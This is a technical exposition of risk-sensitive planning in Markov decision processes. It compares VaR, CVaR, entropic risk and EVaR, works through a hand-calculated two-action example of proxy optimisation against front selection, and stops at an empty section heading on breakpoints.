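# Computing the full front of optimal policies across risk levels in Markov decision processes

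## Policies, returns and measures of risk

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers use MDPs for stock control and engineers use them for robots. They also underlie most of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The standard task is to find the decision rule with the highest average total reward. In a hospital or a car, this may not be enough, because a rule that does well on average can still occasionally fail badly. Planners therefore often replace the average with a measure of risk, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes and has a parameter that sets the degree of caution.

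A planner usually fixes the degree of caution and then computes the best policy for it. The alternative is to compute every policy that is best for some degree of caution, compare their trade-offs, and then choose one. This collection of policies is usually called a front.

### Decisions over a finite horizon

Marthe (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, introduces the model with the example of a bicycle shop. Each evening of a sales season, the manager counts the bicycles in stock and decides how many to order. The order arrives overnight, and the next day's demand is random. The shop earns money from sales and pays to store unsold bicycles. The number in stock is the state x, the order is the action a, and the day's profit is the reward r. The horizon H is the length of the season in days. The process is "Markov" because the current state and action determine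 the probabilities p(x′ | x, a) of the next state x′, whatever happened earlier.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time step, so for the shop it is a table with one order size for each stock level on each day. The day matters because a large order that makes sense in the first week would leave unsold stock on the last evening. The return R is the sum of the rewards over the season. It is random, since the same policy earns different profits in different seasons, and each policy has its own distribution of returns.

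To find the policy with the highest mean return, the manager can work backwards from the end of the season. Let V_t(x) be the best achievable mean profit from day t onwards with x bicycles in stock. After the last day there is nothing left to earn, so V_H(x) = 0. For each earlier day,

V_t(x) = max over a of Σ p(x′ | x, a) · [ r(x, a, x′) + V_{t+1}(x′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The order that attains the maximum goes into the table. This is dynamic programming, and the equation is the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who introduced MDPs in the 1950s. The work grows in proportion to H times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a shop with 11 stock levels, 11 order sizes and 100 days that comes to about 133,000 small calculations, whereas the number of different tables the manager could write down has more than 1,100 digits.

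The shortcut works because a plan that is best from the start is also best from every state it may lead to. Bellman named this the principle of optimality. It lets the manager decide what to do on the last day first, without considering what happened earlier in the season.

A similar backward sweep can compute the full return distribution of a fixed policy instead of just its mean. It shifts the distribution for each next state by the reward and mixes the results using the probabilities p as weights. Any measure of risk can then be computed directly from the return distribution, although the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the horizon. Evaluating a given policy is therefore fairly simple in principle, but finding the best one is harder.

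### What each measure counts and what it leaves out

The mean does not measure how widely outcomes spread. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 to a sure payment of 50. Both have a mean of 50, but most people take the sure payment.

To illustrate the alternatives, suppose an ordering policy loses the shop 10 thousand euros in 5% of seasons, breaks even in 15% and earns 10 thousand euros in the remaining 80%. The mean return is 7.5 thousand euros.

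The threshold probability, P(R ≤ T), is the probability that the return R is at most a chosen level T. For T = 0, it is 20% here. It does not measure how far the return falls below T, so a season that breaks even counts as much as one that loses 10.

Value at risk (VaR) turns the question round and fixes the probability instead of the level. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, illustrate the difference with a farmer who fears a poor harvest. The farmer may ask for the chance of a yield below two tons, which is a threshold probability, or for the yield to expect with 90% confidence, which is a VaR. At risk level α the definition is

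VaR_α(R) = the smallest z such that P(R ≤ z) > α,

or, strictly, the infimum of such z. A smaller α means more caution. (Some authors write "≥ α" in place of "> α". The two versions differ only when the distribution has a gap exactly at α.) For the shop, VaR at α = 0.1 is 0, because a loss has a probability of only 5%. If that loss were 1,000 instead of 10, VaR would still be 0: it leaves out how bad the outcomes below the quantile are. Marthe notes that critics cited this blindness to extreme events after the 2008 financial crisis.

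*Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017) also points out that VaR is not subadditive, so it can penalise diversification. For example, if two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100, each loan alone has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.05. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one default, so the VaR of the pair is −100.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes:

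CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_γ(R) dγ, with γ running from 0 to α.

Of the worst 10% of the shop's seasons, half return −10 and half return 0, so its CVaR at that level is −5. CVaR reflects the depth of the losses, and it has replaced VaR in the Basel III banking rules. It ignores all outcomes above the worst α share, so a policy that doubled the profit in good seasons would score no better.

The entropic risk measure works differently. For a risk parameter β it is

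ERM_β(R) = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

and at β = 0 it equals the mean. Positive values of β favour gambles, so only β ≤ 0 matters for safety. With a negative β the exponential is large where the return is low, and bad outcomes dominate the average inside the logarithm. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace its use in MDPs to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. Near zero, a series expansion gives

ERM_β(R) = E[R] + (β/2) Var[R] + terms that vanish faster than β,

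so a slightly negative β subtracts a small multiple of the variance from the mean. For the shop the variance is 28.75. At β = −0.01 the expansion gives 7.356 and the exact value is 7.351. For a normally distributed return the formula is exact at every β.

At the other extreme, as β goes to minus infinity, the measure tends to the worst return, however improbable it is. This happens because the exponential of the worst return dominates all the others. If the worst return m has probability q, the measure comes close to m + (log q)/β, and the second term goes to zero. At β = −1 the shop's value is −7.0, and its limit is −10.

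The entropic measure takes every outcome into account, but its parameter β is hard to interpret because a given value does not correspond to a fixed share of outcomes. The effect of β also depends on the units. A manager who switches from thousands of euros to euros must divide β by 1,000 to keep the same preferences. Marthe and colleagues remark that practitioners tend to prefer VaR and CVaR for this reason.

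### From the Chernoff bound to EVaR

A short inequality connects the entropic measure with the others. Take any β ≤ 0 and any level T. Whenever R ≤ T, the product β(R − T) is zero or positive, and exp(β(R − T)) is at least 1. When R > T, the exponential is still positive. It is therefore never smaller than an indicator that equals 1 if R ≤ T and 0 otherwise. Averaging both gives the Chernoff bound:

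P(R ≤ T) ≤ exp(−βT) E[exp(βR)].

Now set the right-hand side equal to α and solve for T, with β < 0. The solution is

T = ERM_β(R) − (log α)/β.

At this T the probability of a return at or below T is no more than α, which means that T cannot exceed VaR_α(R). Every negative β thus supplies a lower bound on VaR. The best of them is the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced:

EVaR_α(R) = the supremum over β < 0 of [ ERM_β(R) − (log α)/β ].

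Because log α and β are both negative, the second term subtracts a positive amount, which is very large when β is near zero and shrinks as β decreases. But ERM_β(R) also falls towards the worst case as β decreases. For the shop at α = 0.1, the best compromise is near β = −0.31, where EVaR is about −8.3.

CVaR lies between the other two:

VaR_α(R) ≥ CVaR_α(R) ≥ EVaR_α(R).

For the shop, VaR, CVaR and EVaR are 0, −5 and −8.3. CVaR cannot exceed VaR because it averages VaR over levels up to α, and VaR at those levels is never higher than at α. EVaR cannot exceed CVaR either, which follows from two formulas in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023). CVaR is the lowest mean obtainable by changing the outcomes' probabilities without increasing any of them by more than a factor of 1/α. EVaR is also the lowest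 mean obtainable by changing the probabilities, but the limit is on the average logarithm of the growth factor, taken under the new probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which must not exceed log(1/α). If no single factor exceeds 1/α, the average logarithm cannot exceed log(1/α), so every change allowed for CVaR is also allowed for EVaR, and a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher.

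EVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and falls to the worst case as α approaches 0. Its weakness as a substitute for VaR or CVaR is that its value doesn't show how far below them it lies. The gap is small when the return has thin tails, which is typical when many modest rewards accumulate over time, and it can be wide when the return depends mostly on a few large outcomes, as in the shop example.

Sign conventions differ across the literature. Here larger values of R are better, and risk lies in the lower tail. Finance texts often treat the random quantity as a loss, which reverses all the inequalities. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* and *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) both do this. In the latter, a survey of robot planning and control, EVaR is an upper bound and the order is VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR. *RASR* (2022) uses rewards and has the same order as above, but its confidence level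 corresponds to our 1 − α, so 0.95 there means α = 0.05 here. It also swaps the letters α and β. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use rewards but report VaR and CVaR with the sign flipped, and their risk parameter γ is our −β. Replacing R with −R, and α with 1 − α where necessary, translates between the quantile conventions.

### Why plain dynamic programming fails

Marthe gives an example in which the principle of optimality fails for VaR at α = 0.25. With probability 2/3 the process goes to a state that pays 1. With probability 1/3 it goes to a state U that offers a choice between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Someone who starts in U prefers the sure payment, whose VaR is 0.5, to the gamble, whose VaR is 0. At the beginning of the process the preference is reversed, because a plan to take the sure payment has a VaR of 0.5 and a plan to gamble has a VaR of 1. Over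 the whole process the gamble yields 0 with probability only 1/6, so this outcome falls within the worst quarter, which VaR leaves out.

A backward sweep chooses an action in U before accounting for the probability of reaching U, so it picks the wrong one. CVaR has the same problem. With the sure payment lowered to 0.4 and α = 0.5, the sure payment has a CVaR of 0.4 in U and the gamble has a CVaR of 0. Measured from the start, however, the plan with the sure payment has a CVaR of 0.6 and the plan with the gamble has a higher CVaR of 0.67.

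A second problem is that the best action can depend on past rewards. Suppose the shop manager wants to minimise the probability of finishing the season at or below zero. On the last evening, with three bicycles in stock, a manager who is 5 ahead has no reason to take a risk, while one who is 5 behind may need a large order and a lucky day. The stock and the date are the same, so a Markov policy must treat both cases the same way. Of the measures defined above, only the entropic one, which includes the mean as a special case, avoids both problems.

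The standard repair is to enlarge the state. The augmented state is the pair (x, c), where c is the reward accumulated so far. For any function f of the final total, the recursion starts from V_H(x, c) = f(c) and continues with

V_t(x, c) = max over a of Σ p(x′ | x, a) · V_{t+1}(x′, c + r(x, a, x′)).

For the threshold probability, f(c) is −1 if c ≤ T and 0 otherwise. Solving the problem for different thresholds also settles VaR, since the best VaR is the highest level that some policy undershoots with probability no more than α. CVaR takes one more step. It has an equivalent form,

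CVaR_α(R) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − R, 0)] },

and for a fixed z the part that depends on the policy is again the mean of a function of the final total. The planner solves the augmented problem for one z after another and keeps the best result. The value as a function of z need not be concave, so a simple hill-climbing search can stop in the wrong place.

The added computation grows with the number of different totals c. Marthe bounds the number of totals after t steps by the number of ways to choose t items from k with repetition, where k is the number of different reward values. After ten steps, this bound is 92,378 for ten reward values and more than 40 trillion for a hundred. The count stays manageable if all rewards are multiples of a common unit, because many sums then coincide. If the only reward arrives at the end of the episode, tracking the total adds no computation.

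An alternative that became popular in reinforcement learning adds the current risk level to the state instead of the accumulated reward. Hau and colleagues proved that for CVaR and EVaR this method can return a suboptimal policy however finely one divides the risk levels, and their counterexamples need only a single time step. Researchers had believed that one run would yield the optimal policies for all risk levels, which made the method attractive for computing fronts. It can fail because the true problem fixes a policy first and then takes the least favourable change of probabilities, while the recursion reverses that order. The recursion therefore allows a different policy for each change of probabilities, and the value it computes can be too high. The method does work for VaR, and the negative result for CVaR and EVaR does not affect augmentation with accumulated reward.

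### Two different things called a front

A planner who cares about both the mean return and a measure of risk may have no policy that is best on both. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on both and better on one. The Pareto set contains all such policies, and plotting their means against their risk values gives the trade-off curve.

Scalarisation combines the two objectives into one number, such as a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, and the planner varies the weights. If both weights are positive, each solution is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies may never appear. Suppose three policies have means of 10, 8 and 6 and CVaRs of 0, 2 and 6. The middle policy is Pareto-optimal, but for any weights, one of the other two has a higher sum. To find the middle policy, the planner would have to maximise the mean subject to a minimum CVaR of, say, 2.

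The entropic front, which Marthe and colleagues call the optimality front, is a list of the policies that are optimal for the entropic risk measure at some β, each with the range of β on which it is optimal. A value of β at which the optimal policy changes is a breakpoint. Each β sets a single objective, and the front shows how the optimal policy changes as β moves from 0 towards greater caution.

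A policy can belong to the entropic front without being Pareto-optimal for the mean and CVaR. Suppose the bicycle shop chooses between two suppliers. With supplier A it loses 2 in 10% of seasons. With supplier B it loses 10 in 1% of seasons and breaks even in 9%. In the other 90% it earns 10 with either supplier. A is not Pareto-optimal, because B has both the higher mean, 8.9 against 8.8, and the higher CVaR at α = 0.1, −1 against −2. But A's worst loss is smaller, so A is optimal under the entropic criterion when β is far enough below zero. Conversely, the policy with the best CVaR may depend on accumulated reward, whereas for every β there is an optimal entropic policy that is Markov.

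The entropic front can nevertheless serve someone whose real concern is VaR, CVaR or a threshold probability. One way is proxy optimisation, which chooses the policy that maximises a tractable bound in place of the measure itself. For VaR and CVaR the bound is EVaR, and since the order of two maximisations does not matter,

max over policies of EVaR_α(R) = the supremum over β < 0 of [ max over policies of ERM_β(R) − (log α)/β ].

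For each β, the inner maximum is an ordinary entropic problem, so the resulting policy is optimal for some β and therefore belongs to the entropic front. For a threshold probability, the planner minimises the Chernoff bound over β and policies in the same way.

But the policy with the best bound may not have the best VaR or CVaR. Front selection therefore evaluates every policy on the entropic front by the chosen measure and keeps the best. Marthe presents it as a case of generalised policy improvement, an existing technique in reinforcement learning. The planner computes the front once and can reuse it for another α, threshold or measure. Proxy optimisation picks a policy that is on the front, so front selection with a complete front never does worse on the chosen measure. It may still do worse than the best policy on the augmented state.

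## A calculation by hand: frequent small losses against a rare large one

One decision with two actions is enough to calculate exactly how much front selection can gain over proxy optimisation, and at which risk levels. Action S (small) loses 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Action L (large) loses 2 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. Their mean returns are −0.5 and −0.02.

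This example uses a test problem that Marthe and colleagues built for their breakpoint search, but with the signs of the rewards reversed. In the original, the actions give rewards of 1 or 2 with the same probabilities, and the action with the rare, larger reward becomes optimal once β exceeds about 3.9. With losses instead of gains, the switch happens at a negative β, where the objective is risk-averse.

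A careful person could defend either choice. L almost never loses anything, and S can never lose more than 1.

### One breakpoint

For negative β, the action with the higher entropic value is the one with the lower E[exp(βR)]. Let x = exp(−β), so that x is 1 at β = 0 and grows with caution. A loss of 1 then contributes x to the expectation and a loss of 2 contributes x²:

S: 1/2 + x/2

L: 99/100 + x²/100

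The two expressions are equal when x² − 50x + 49 = 0, so x = 1 or x = 49. The root x = 1 corresponds to β = 0, where both expressions equal 1 for any pair of actions. At that point the actions are compared by their means, and L has the better mean. L has the lower expression when x is between 1 and 49, and S has the lower one when x is above 49. The entropic front therefore consists of L for β from 0 down to −ln 49, about −3.89, and S for every β below that.

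At β = −1, the entropic values are −0.62 for S and −0.06 for L. At the breakpoint, both are −0.83. At β = −6, they are −0.88 for S and −1.23 for L.

### The switching points of CVaR and EVaR

For any α up to 1/2, the worst α share of S's outcomes consists entirely of losses of 1, so S has a CVaR of −1. L loses 2 in the worst 1% of its outcomes, so its CVaR is −2 for α up to 0.01 and −2 × 0.01/α, or −0.02/α, for larger α. The two CVaRs are equal at α = 0.02, so by this measure S is the better action only when the planner considers less than the worst 2% of outcomes.

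For α up to 1/2, S's EVaR is also exactly −1, because it lies between the worst return and CVaR, and both are −1.

To find where L's EVaR crosses −1, take the Chernoff bound on the probability that L returns −1 or less. In terms of x it is

(0.99 + 0.01x²)/x = 0.99/x + 0.01x.

This bound is smallest at x = √99, about 9.95, where it equals 2√0.0099, or about 0.199. L's EVaR reaches −1 exactly when α is at least this value. For smaller α, EVaR ranks S above L.

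The true probability that L loses 1 or more is 0.01, so even the best Chernoff bound is about twenty times too high. The bound is exact for S, so comparing the two actions by their bounds puts L at a disadvantage that comes from the method rather than from L's outcomes.

The switching point is 0.02 for CVaR and 0.199 for EVaR, about ten times as large. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (Agrawal, Doko and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both measures in terms of changed probabilities, for returns with finitely many values, and these explain the difference. Under either measure, L scores −1 when the least favourable change raises the probability of its loss from 1/100 to 1/2, a factor of 50. CVaR caps this factor at 1/α, so α must be 1/50 or less. EVaR caps the average logarithm of the factors for both outcomes, weighted by their new probabilities, at log(1/α). The probability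 of no loss falls from 0.99 to 0.5, a factor of 0.505, and both outcomes have weight ½. The average is ½ log 50 + ½ log 0.505 = log 5.03, so α must be 1/5.03 = 0.199 or less.

### What the wrong action costs

When α is between 0.02 and 0.199, proxy optimisation picks S although L has the better CVaR. At α = 0.1, the EVaR is −1 for S and −1.28 for L, so a planner who maximises EVaR picks S and gets a CVaR of −1. Front selection computes the CVaR of both actions on the front and picks L, whose CVaR is −0.2.

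S has a CVaR and an EVaR of −1 in every row of the table below. The gain is the CVaR from front selection minus the CVaR from proxy optimisation.

| α | CVaR of L | EVaR of L | Proxy optimisation picks | Front selection picks | Gain in CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.067 | −0.814 | L | L | 0 |
| 0.19 | −0.105 | −1.020 | S | L | 0.895 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.282 | S | L | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | −0.4 | −1.535 | S | L | 0.6 |
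| 0.02 | −1 | −1.827 | S | S or L (tie) | 0 |
| 0.01 | −2 | −2 | S | S | 0 |

Between the two switching points the gain is 1 − 0.02/α, which rises with α to almost 0.9 just below α = 0.199. Above that point both methods choose L and the gain is zero. As α decreases, the gain shrinks to zero at α = 0.02, below which S is the better choice. The loss from using the crude substitute is therefore greatest at the least cautious level where the methods disagree, and it shrinks as the planner becomes more cautious. Marthe and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in a small grid world, where the CVaR gain was largest at α = 0.1.

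For VaR, the error from proxy optimisation stays at 1 from α = 0.01 to 0.199, because L's VaR is 0 at every α from 0.01 upwards while S's is −1 up to α = 1/2. For threshold probabilities, proxy optimisation makes no error. At T = −1, the Chernoff bounds are 0.5 for S and 0.199 for L, and the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. L's bound is loose, but this does no harm because the bounds still rank S and L correctly. They also do so at every other threshold from −2 up to the mean of L.

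The error range widens in relative terms as the large loss becomes rarer. If L loses 2 with a small probability p, the CVaR switch is at α = 2p and the EVaR switch is at α = 2√(p(1 − p)). With p = 1/10,000, these are 0.0002 and 0.02, a factor of 100 apart instead of ten, and the largest gain rises to 0.99. This substitute is least accurate for rare, severe accidents, the kind of event that leads people to use a risk measure.

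The search over β can also end at a local maximum. At α = 0.1, the quantity that proxy optimisation maximises has a local peak of −1.28 near β = −2.6, where L is the optimal action. As β decreases further, the quantity falls to −1.42 at the breakpoint, where S becomes optimal, then rises towards −1 without reaching it. It exceeds the first peak only beyond about β = −5.7. A planner whose grid of β values stopped at −5 would therefore miss the higher values and report L, the action with the better CVaR, while a more thorough search would report S. In effect, the exact EVaR solution at α = 0.1 is the worst-case solution, although the planner asked about the worst tenth of outcomes.

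A planner who fixes the risk level at α = 0.1 and optimises EVaR gets S, without learning that L has both a better mean and a better CVaR at the same α. Optimising CVaR exactly removes that error, but a single level can still mislead. At α = 0.01 the answer is again S, whose mean return is 0.48 lower than L's. The planner does not learn that S loses its advantage at α = 0.02, a level that many people would find just as acceptable. The front has two entries here, and a planner who sees both loss distributions can decide whether avoiding a 1% chance of losing 2 is worth accepting an even chance of losing 1.

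This example doesn't show how often such errors occur in typical problems, because it covers a single decision with losses and probabilities chosen to illustrate the error. With other numbers, the two methods could agree at every α.

### A compromise that weighted sums miss

Now add a third action, M, which loses 1.6 with probability 3/16. Its mean return is −0.3. At α = 0.01 the pairs of mean and CVaR are:

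| Action | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| L | −0.02 | −2 |
| M | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| S | −0.5 | −1 |

M has a better CVaR than L and a better mean than S, so it is Pareto-optimal among the three. (This depends on α. From α = 0.0125 upwards L's CVaR is at least −1.6, and L dominates M.)

Suppose the planner gives the mean a weight w between 0 and 1 and CVaR the weight 1 − w. The weighted sums are −2 + 1.98w for L, −1.6 + 1.3w for M and −1 + 0.5w for S. S has a higher sum than M when w is below 0.75, and L has a higher sum than M when w is above 0.59. These ranges cover every possible weight, so M never has the highest sum. On a plot of CVaR against the mean, M lies below the straight line from S to L. At a mean of −0.3, the line is at −1.417 and M is at −1.6.

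M is not on the entropic front either. Its expectation is 13/16 + (3/16)x^1.6, which equals 1 at x = 1, grows faster than L's up to x = 49 and faster than S's after that. At the breakpoint it is 95.7, compared with 25 for S and L. A planner choosing from the front would therefore never see M. This matters only to someone looking for a compromise between CVaR and the mean, because at every α either S or L has a better CVaR than M.

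The problem with weighted sums also arises without CVaR. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the weighted sum as the most common way to combine objectives. It gives an example with two ordinary rewards, in which three of the actions yield the reward pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.3). The third action is Pareto-optimal, but at every weighting one of the other two has a higher weighted sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the convex hull, which contains the policies that some weighted sum selects, from the Pareto front, which can also contain policies that no weighted sum selects.

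The planner would still choose M if it set a minimum on CVaR or used Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues recommend. This method measures how far each action falls short of the best achievable value on each objective, multiplies these shortfalls by weights and minimises the largest. Here the best values are −0.02 for the mean and −1 for CVaR. With weights of 2/3 on the mean and 1/3 on CVaR, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.2 for M, 0.32 for S and 0.33 for L.

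### Tossing a coin

If the planner may choose at random, M is no longer on the front. Suppose the planner chooses S with probability 7/12 and L with probability 5/12. The mean is −0.3, the same as M's. The loss is 2 with probability 1/240 and 1 with probability 7/24. Of the worst 1% of outcomes, 0.417 percentage points are losses of 2 and the remaining 0.583 are losses of 1, so the CVaR is −1.417. This mixture dominates M, whose CVaR is −1.6. Choosing S with probability 2/5 and L with probability 3/5 instead matches M's CVaR and raises the mean to −0.212.

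The first coin lies exactly on the line between S and L, and no coin between two actions can lie above the line that joins them. Tselishchev (2019) proves in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* that the CVaR of a random choice is never higher than the weighted average of the actions' CVaRs. (Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR, and the paper reverses its sign.) The two are equal if the actions share an α-quantile. S and L share one at α = 0.01, because −1 is a 1% quantile of S and every value between −2 and 0 is a 1% quantile of L.

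At other levels, the coin's CVaR can fall far below the line. At α = 0.05, S has a CVaR of −1 and L has −0.4, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives −1.1, which is worse than either. The worst 5% of the coin's outcomes consists of all of L's large losses and enough of S's small ones to make up the rest.

This limits the reach of a theorem about weighted sums. Qiu and colleagues show that if policies may be random and every objective is an expected reward, the achievable combinations form a convex polytope, and weighted sums find every Pareto-optimal policy. CVaR is not an expected reward, so the theorem does not cover it. Suppose only S and L are available and α = 0.015, where their CVaRs are −1 and −1.333. A policy that chooses S with probability 0.75 and L otherwise has a mean of −0.38 and a CVaR of −1.167. No other mixture of the two actions dominates it, but no weighted sum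 selects it, because it lies below the line joining S and L, which has a CVaR of −1.083 at that mean. Randomising therefore creates Pareto-optimal points that weighted sums miss at α = 0.015, although it removed M from the Pareto set at α = 0.01.

Someone who cares about a single risk measure has less reason to randomise. When a coin chooses the action, E[exp(βR)] is the weighted average of the actions' expectations, so the coin's entropic value cannot exceed that of the better action. The same bound holds for VaR and CVaR. *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) proves more generally that some deterministic decision is optimal if the probabilities are known and the risk of a random choice is never lower than the lowest risk among its components. It also shows that measures which combine the mean with a deviation from it can violate the condition on risk,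 and that randomising can help when the probabilities are uncertain.

Combining risk measures can also make a random choice between two actions less risky than either action alone. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives an example in which the risk is the larger of two scores. The first score is a weighted average of the mean cost and the average of the worst 10% of costs, and the second is the average of the worst half. One action costs 5 with probability 0.1, and the other costs 1.4 with probability 0.5. Both have a risk of 1.4, set by the first score for the first action and by the second score for the second. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the risk to 1.2, because it halves the probability of each loss. A planner who weighs the mean against CVaR similarly has two criteria that favour different actions.

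Choosing between S and L by coin toss may be unacceptable in some applications. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners when the actions are medical treatments. The CVaR of −1.417 also applies only before the toss. Once the coin has chosen L, the planner faces a CVaR of −2 at α = 0.01, and by that measure would switch to S if that were still possible.

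## Theorems on how the best policy changes with entropic risk

Unlike the planner with the coin, a planner who uses the entropic risk measure never has a reason to abandon the original plan partway through. Backward induction works for this measure as it does for the mean, and we can use it to prove much about how the best policy changes with β.

### The entropic recursion

The recursion comes from Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper, which, according to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, also gave risk-sensitive MDPs their name. It works because the exponential of a sum is a product. If the bicycle shop earns r today and R′ over the remaining days, then

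exp(β(r + R′)) = exp(βr) · exp(βR′).

For β < 0, a higher entropic value means a lower E[exp(βR)]. Let W_t(x) be the lowest value of this expectation that any policy can achieve from day t onwards with x bicycles in stock. After the last day W_H(x) = 1, and for each earlier day

W_t(x) = min over a of Σ p(x′ | x, a) · exp(β r(x, a, x′)) · W_{t+1}(x′).

The factors in front of W_{t+1}(x′) are never negative, so lowering tomorrow's value can never raise today's sum. The manager can therefore settle tomorrow's order without knowing how likely tomorrow's state is. Taking logarithms, with V_t = (1/β) log W_t, gives the same recursion in units of profit:

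V_t(x) = max over a of (1/β) log Σ p(x′ | x, a) exp(β[ r(x, a, x′) + V_{t+1}(x′) ]).

Past profits don't affect which order is best either. A profit of c earned so far multiplies the expectation by exp(βc) whichever order the manager places, so the manager who is 5 ahead and the one who is 5 behind now make the same choice.

Marthe shows as a consequence that some deterministic Markov policy is always optimal, and that a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach. For each β, the sweep takes about as many steps as the one for the mean. The recursion can also evaluate a randomised policy. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives this version, in which the average over actions goes inside the exponential, next to the average over next states.

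### No other continuous measure

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proved that distributional reinforcement learning cannot exactly optimise other measures of risk. Researchers had hoped it could, because its sweep stores the whole return distribution for each state instead of one number.

They consider a planner who works backwards as usual. For each action, the planner builds the return distribution from the distributions stored for the next states. The planner then picks the action whose distribution scores best on the chosen measure, stores that distribution and moves one step back. For the mean and the entropic measure, this finds an optimal policy in every MDP. Among measures that vary continuously with the distribution, it does so for no others, except those that rank distributions in the same order as one of these. (Continuity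 here means that moving a little probability a short distance changes the measure only slightly.)

The proof relies on two conditions that any such measure must satisfy. The planner chooses an action in a state before taking into account how likely that state is. So if the measure ranks distribution A above distribution B, it must still do so when both are mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportions (the independence condition). The planner also ignores the reward collected on the way to the state, so the ranking must also hold when the same amount is added to every outcome of both distributions (the translation condition).

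By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, independence and continuity together imply that the measure ranks distributions by E[f(R)] for some utility function f. Translation then fixes the shape of f. Take a fair coin that pays 0 or h, and let m(h) be the sure payment that is exactly as good. By the translation condition, the two remain equally good when x is added to both:

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + m(h)) for every x.

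Differentiating once with respect to h and setting x and h to 0 gives m′(0) = ½. Differentiating again and setting h = 0 gives ½ f″(x) = m″(0) f′(x) + ¼ f″(x), which simplifies to f″ = λf′ with the constant λ = 4m″(0). The solutions are straight lines, which give the mean, and exponentials, which give the entropic measure. Marthe's thesis adds a second proof that does not require f to be differentiable.

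The theorem covers CVaR, which is continuous. It does not cover VaR, which is discontinuous, but the earlier example with the sure payment of 0.5 shows directly that VaR violates independence. Mixing in a likely payment of 1 reversed the preference in that example.

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) calls the entropic measure the only risk measure with a dynamic-programming decomposition, which is a little too strong. The worst return also has one, although it is discontinuous and is the limit of the entropic measure as β goes to minus infinity. Marthe gives another case, a measure that equals 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. It violates the translation condition, but any policy that maximises the worst return also maximises this measure.

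The theorem also applies to methods that must work in every MDP without extra state variables. If the state includes the accumulated reward, the translation condition is no longer needed. Pires and colleagues (2025), whose work Marthe discusses, showed that in that case a distributional sweep can optimise a continuous measure if and only if the measure is an expected utility.

Human preferences often violate independence. In Marthe's version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a sure 10 million dollars to a 90% chance of 15 million, but most also prefer a 9% chance of 15 million to a 10% chance of 10 million. Mixing each lottery in the first pair with a 90% chance of nothing gives the second pair, so no expected utility, and hence no value of β, fits both choices.

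### Finitely many policies

The 2025 paper by Marthe and colleagues defined the front by dividing the range of β into pieces and assigning a single optimal policy to each. The thesis fixes two gaps in this definition. First, several policies may be optimal at once because they have the same return distribution, so the thesis treats such policies as one. Second, a policy may be optimal only at an isolated β. Suppose a third action in the example of S and L loses 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 1/200, which is the same return distribution as choosing between S and L with a fair coin. Its expectation E[exp(βR)] is the average of theirs, so for negative β it ties for best only at the breakpoint, −ln 49. The thesis removes such isolated points and keeps only policies that are optimal on an interval.

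With this definition, the front is unique and contains finitely many policies. The proof starts from the number of deterministic Markov policies, which is |A|^(|X|H) for |A| actions, |X| states and H time steps. For two policies with different return distributions, consider the difference

D(β) = E[exp(βR₁)] − E[exp(βR₂)] = Σ a_i exp(βx_i),

where the x_i are the possible returns and a_i is the difference between the two policies' probabilities of x_i. D cannot be zero everywhere, because E[exp(βR)] as a function of β determines the distribution of a bounded return. As a finite sum of exponentials, D is also analytic: around every point it equals a power series. The zeros of such a function are isolated, so a bounded range of β contains only finitely many. Between neighbouring zeros of all these differences, the ranking of the policies cannot change, and one policy stays best. The best policy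 is therefore piecewise constant in β.

It may still come back after losing its place. Suppose action J loses 2 with probability 0.35 and otherwise nothing. Action K loses 1 with probability 0.7, 3 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. With x = exp(−β), K's expectation minus J's is

0.05(x³ − 7x² + 14x − 8) = 0.05(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4).

J is best for β from 0 to −ln 2 (about −0.69), K is best from there to −ln 4 (about −1.39), and J is best again below that. J has the better mean (−0.7 against −0.85) and the better worst case, but a moderately cautious planner prefers K because it rarely loses more than 1. A policy that is optimal at two values of β therefore may not be optimal everywhere between them.

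### The last breakpoint and the number of breakpoints

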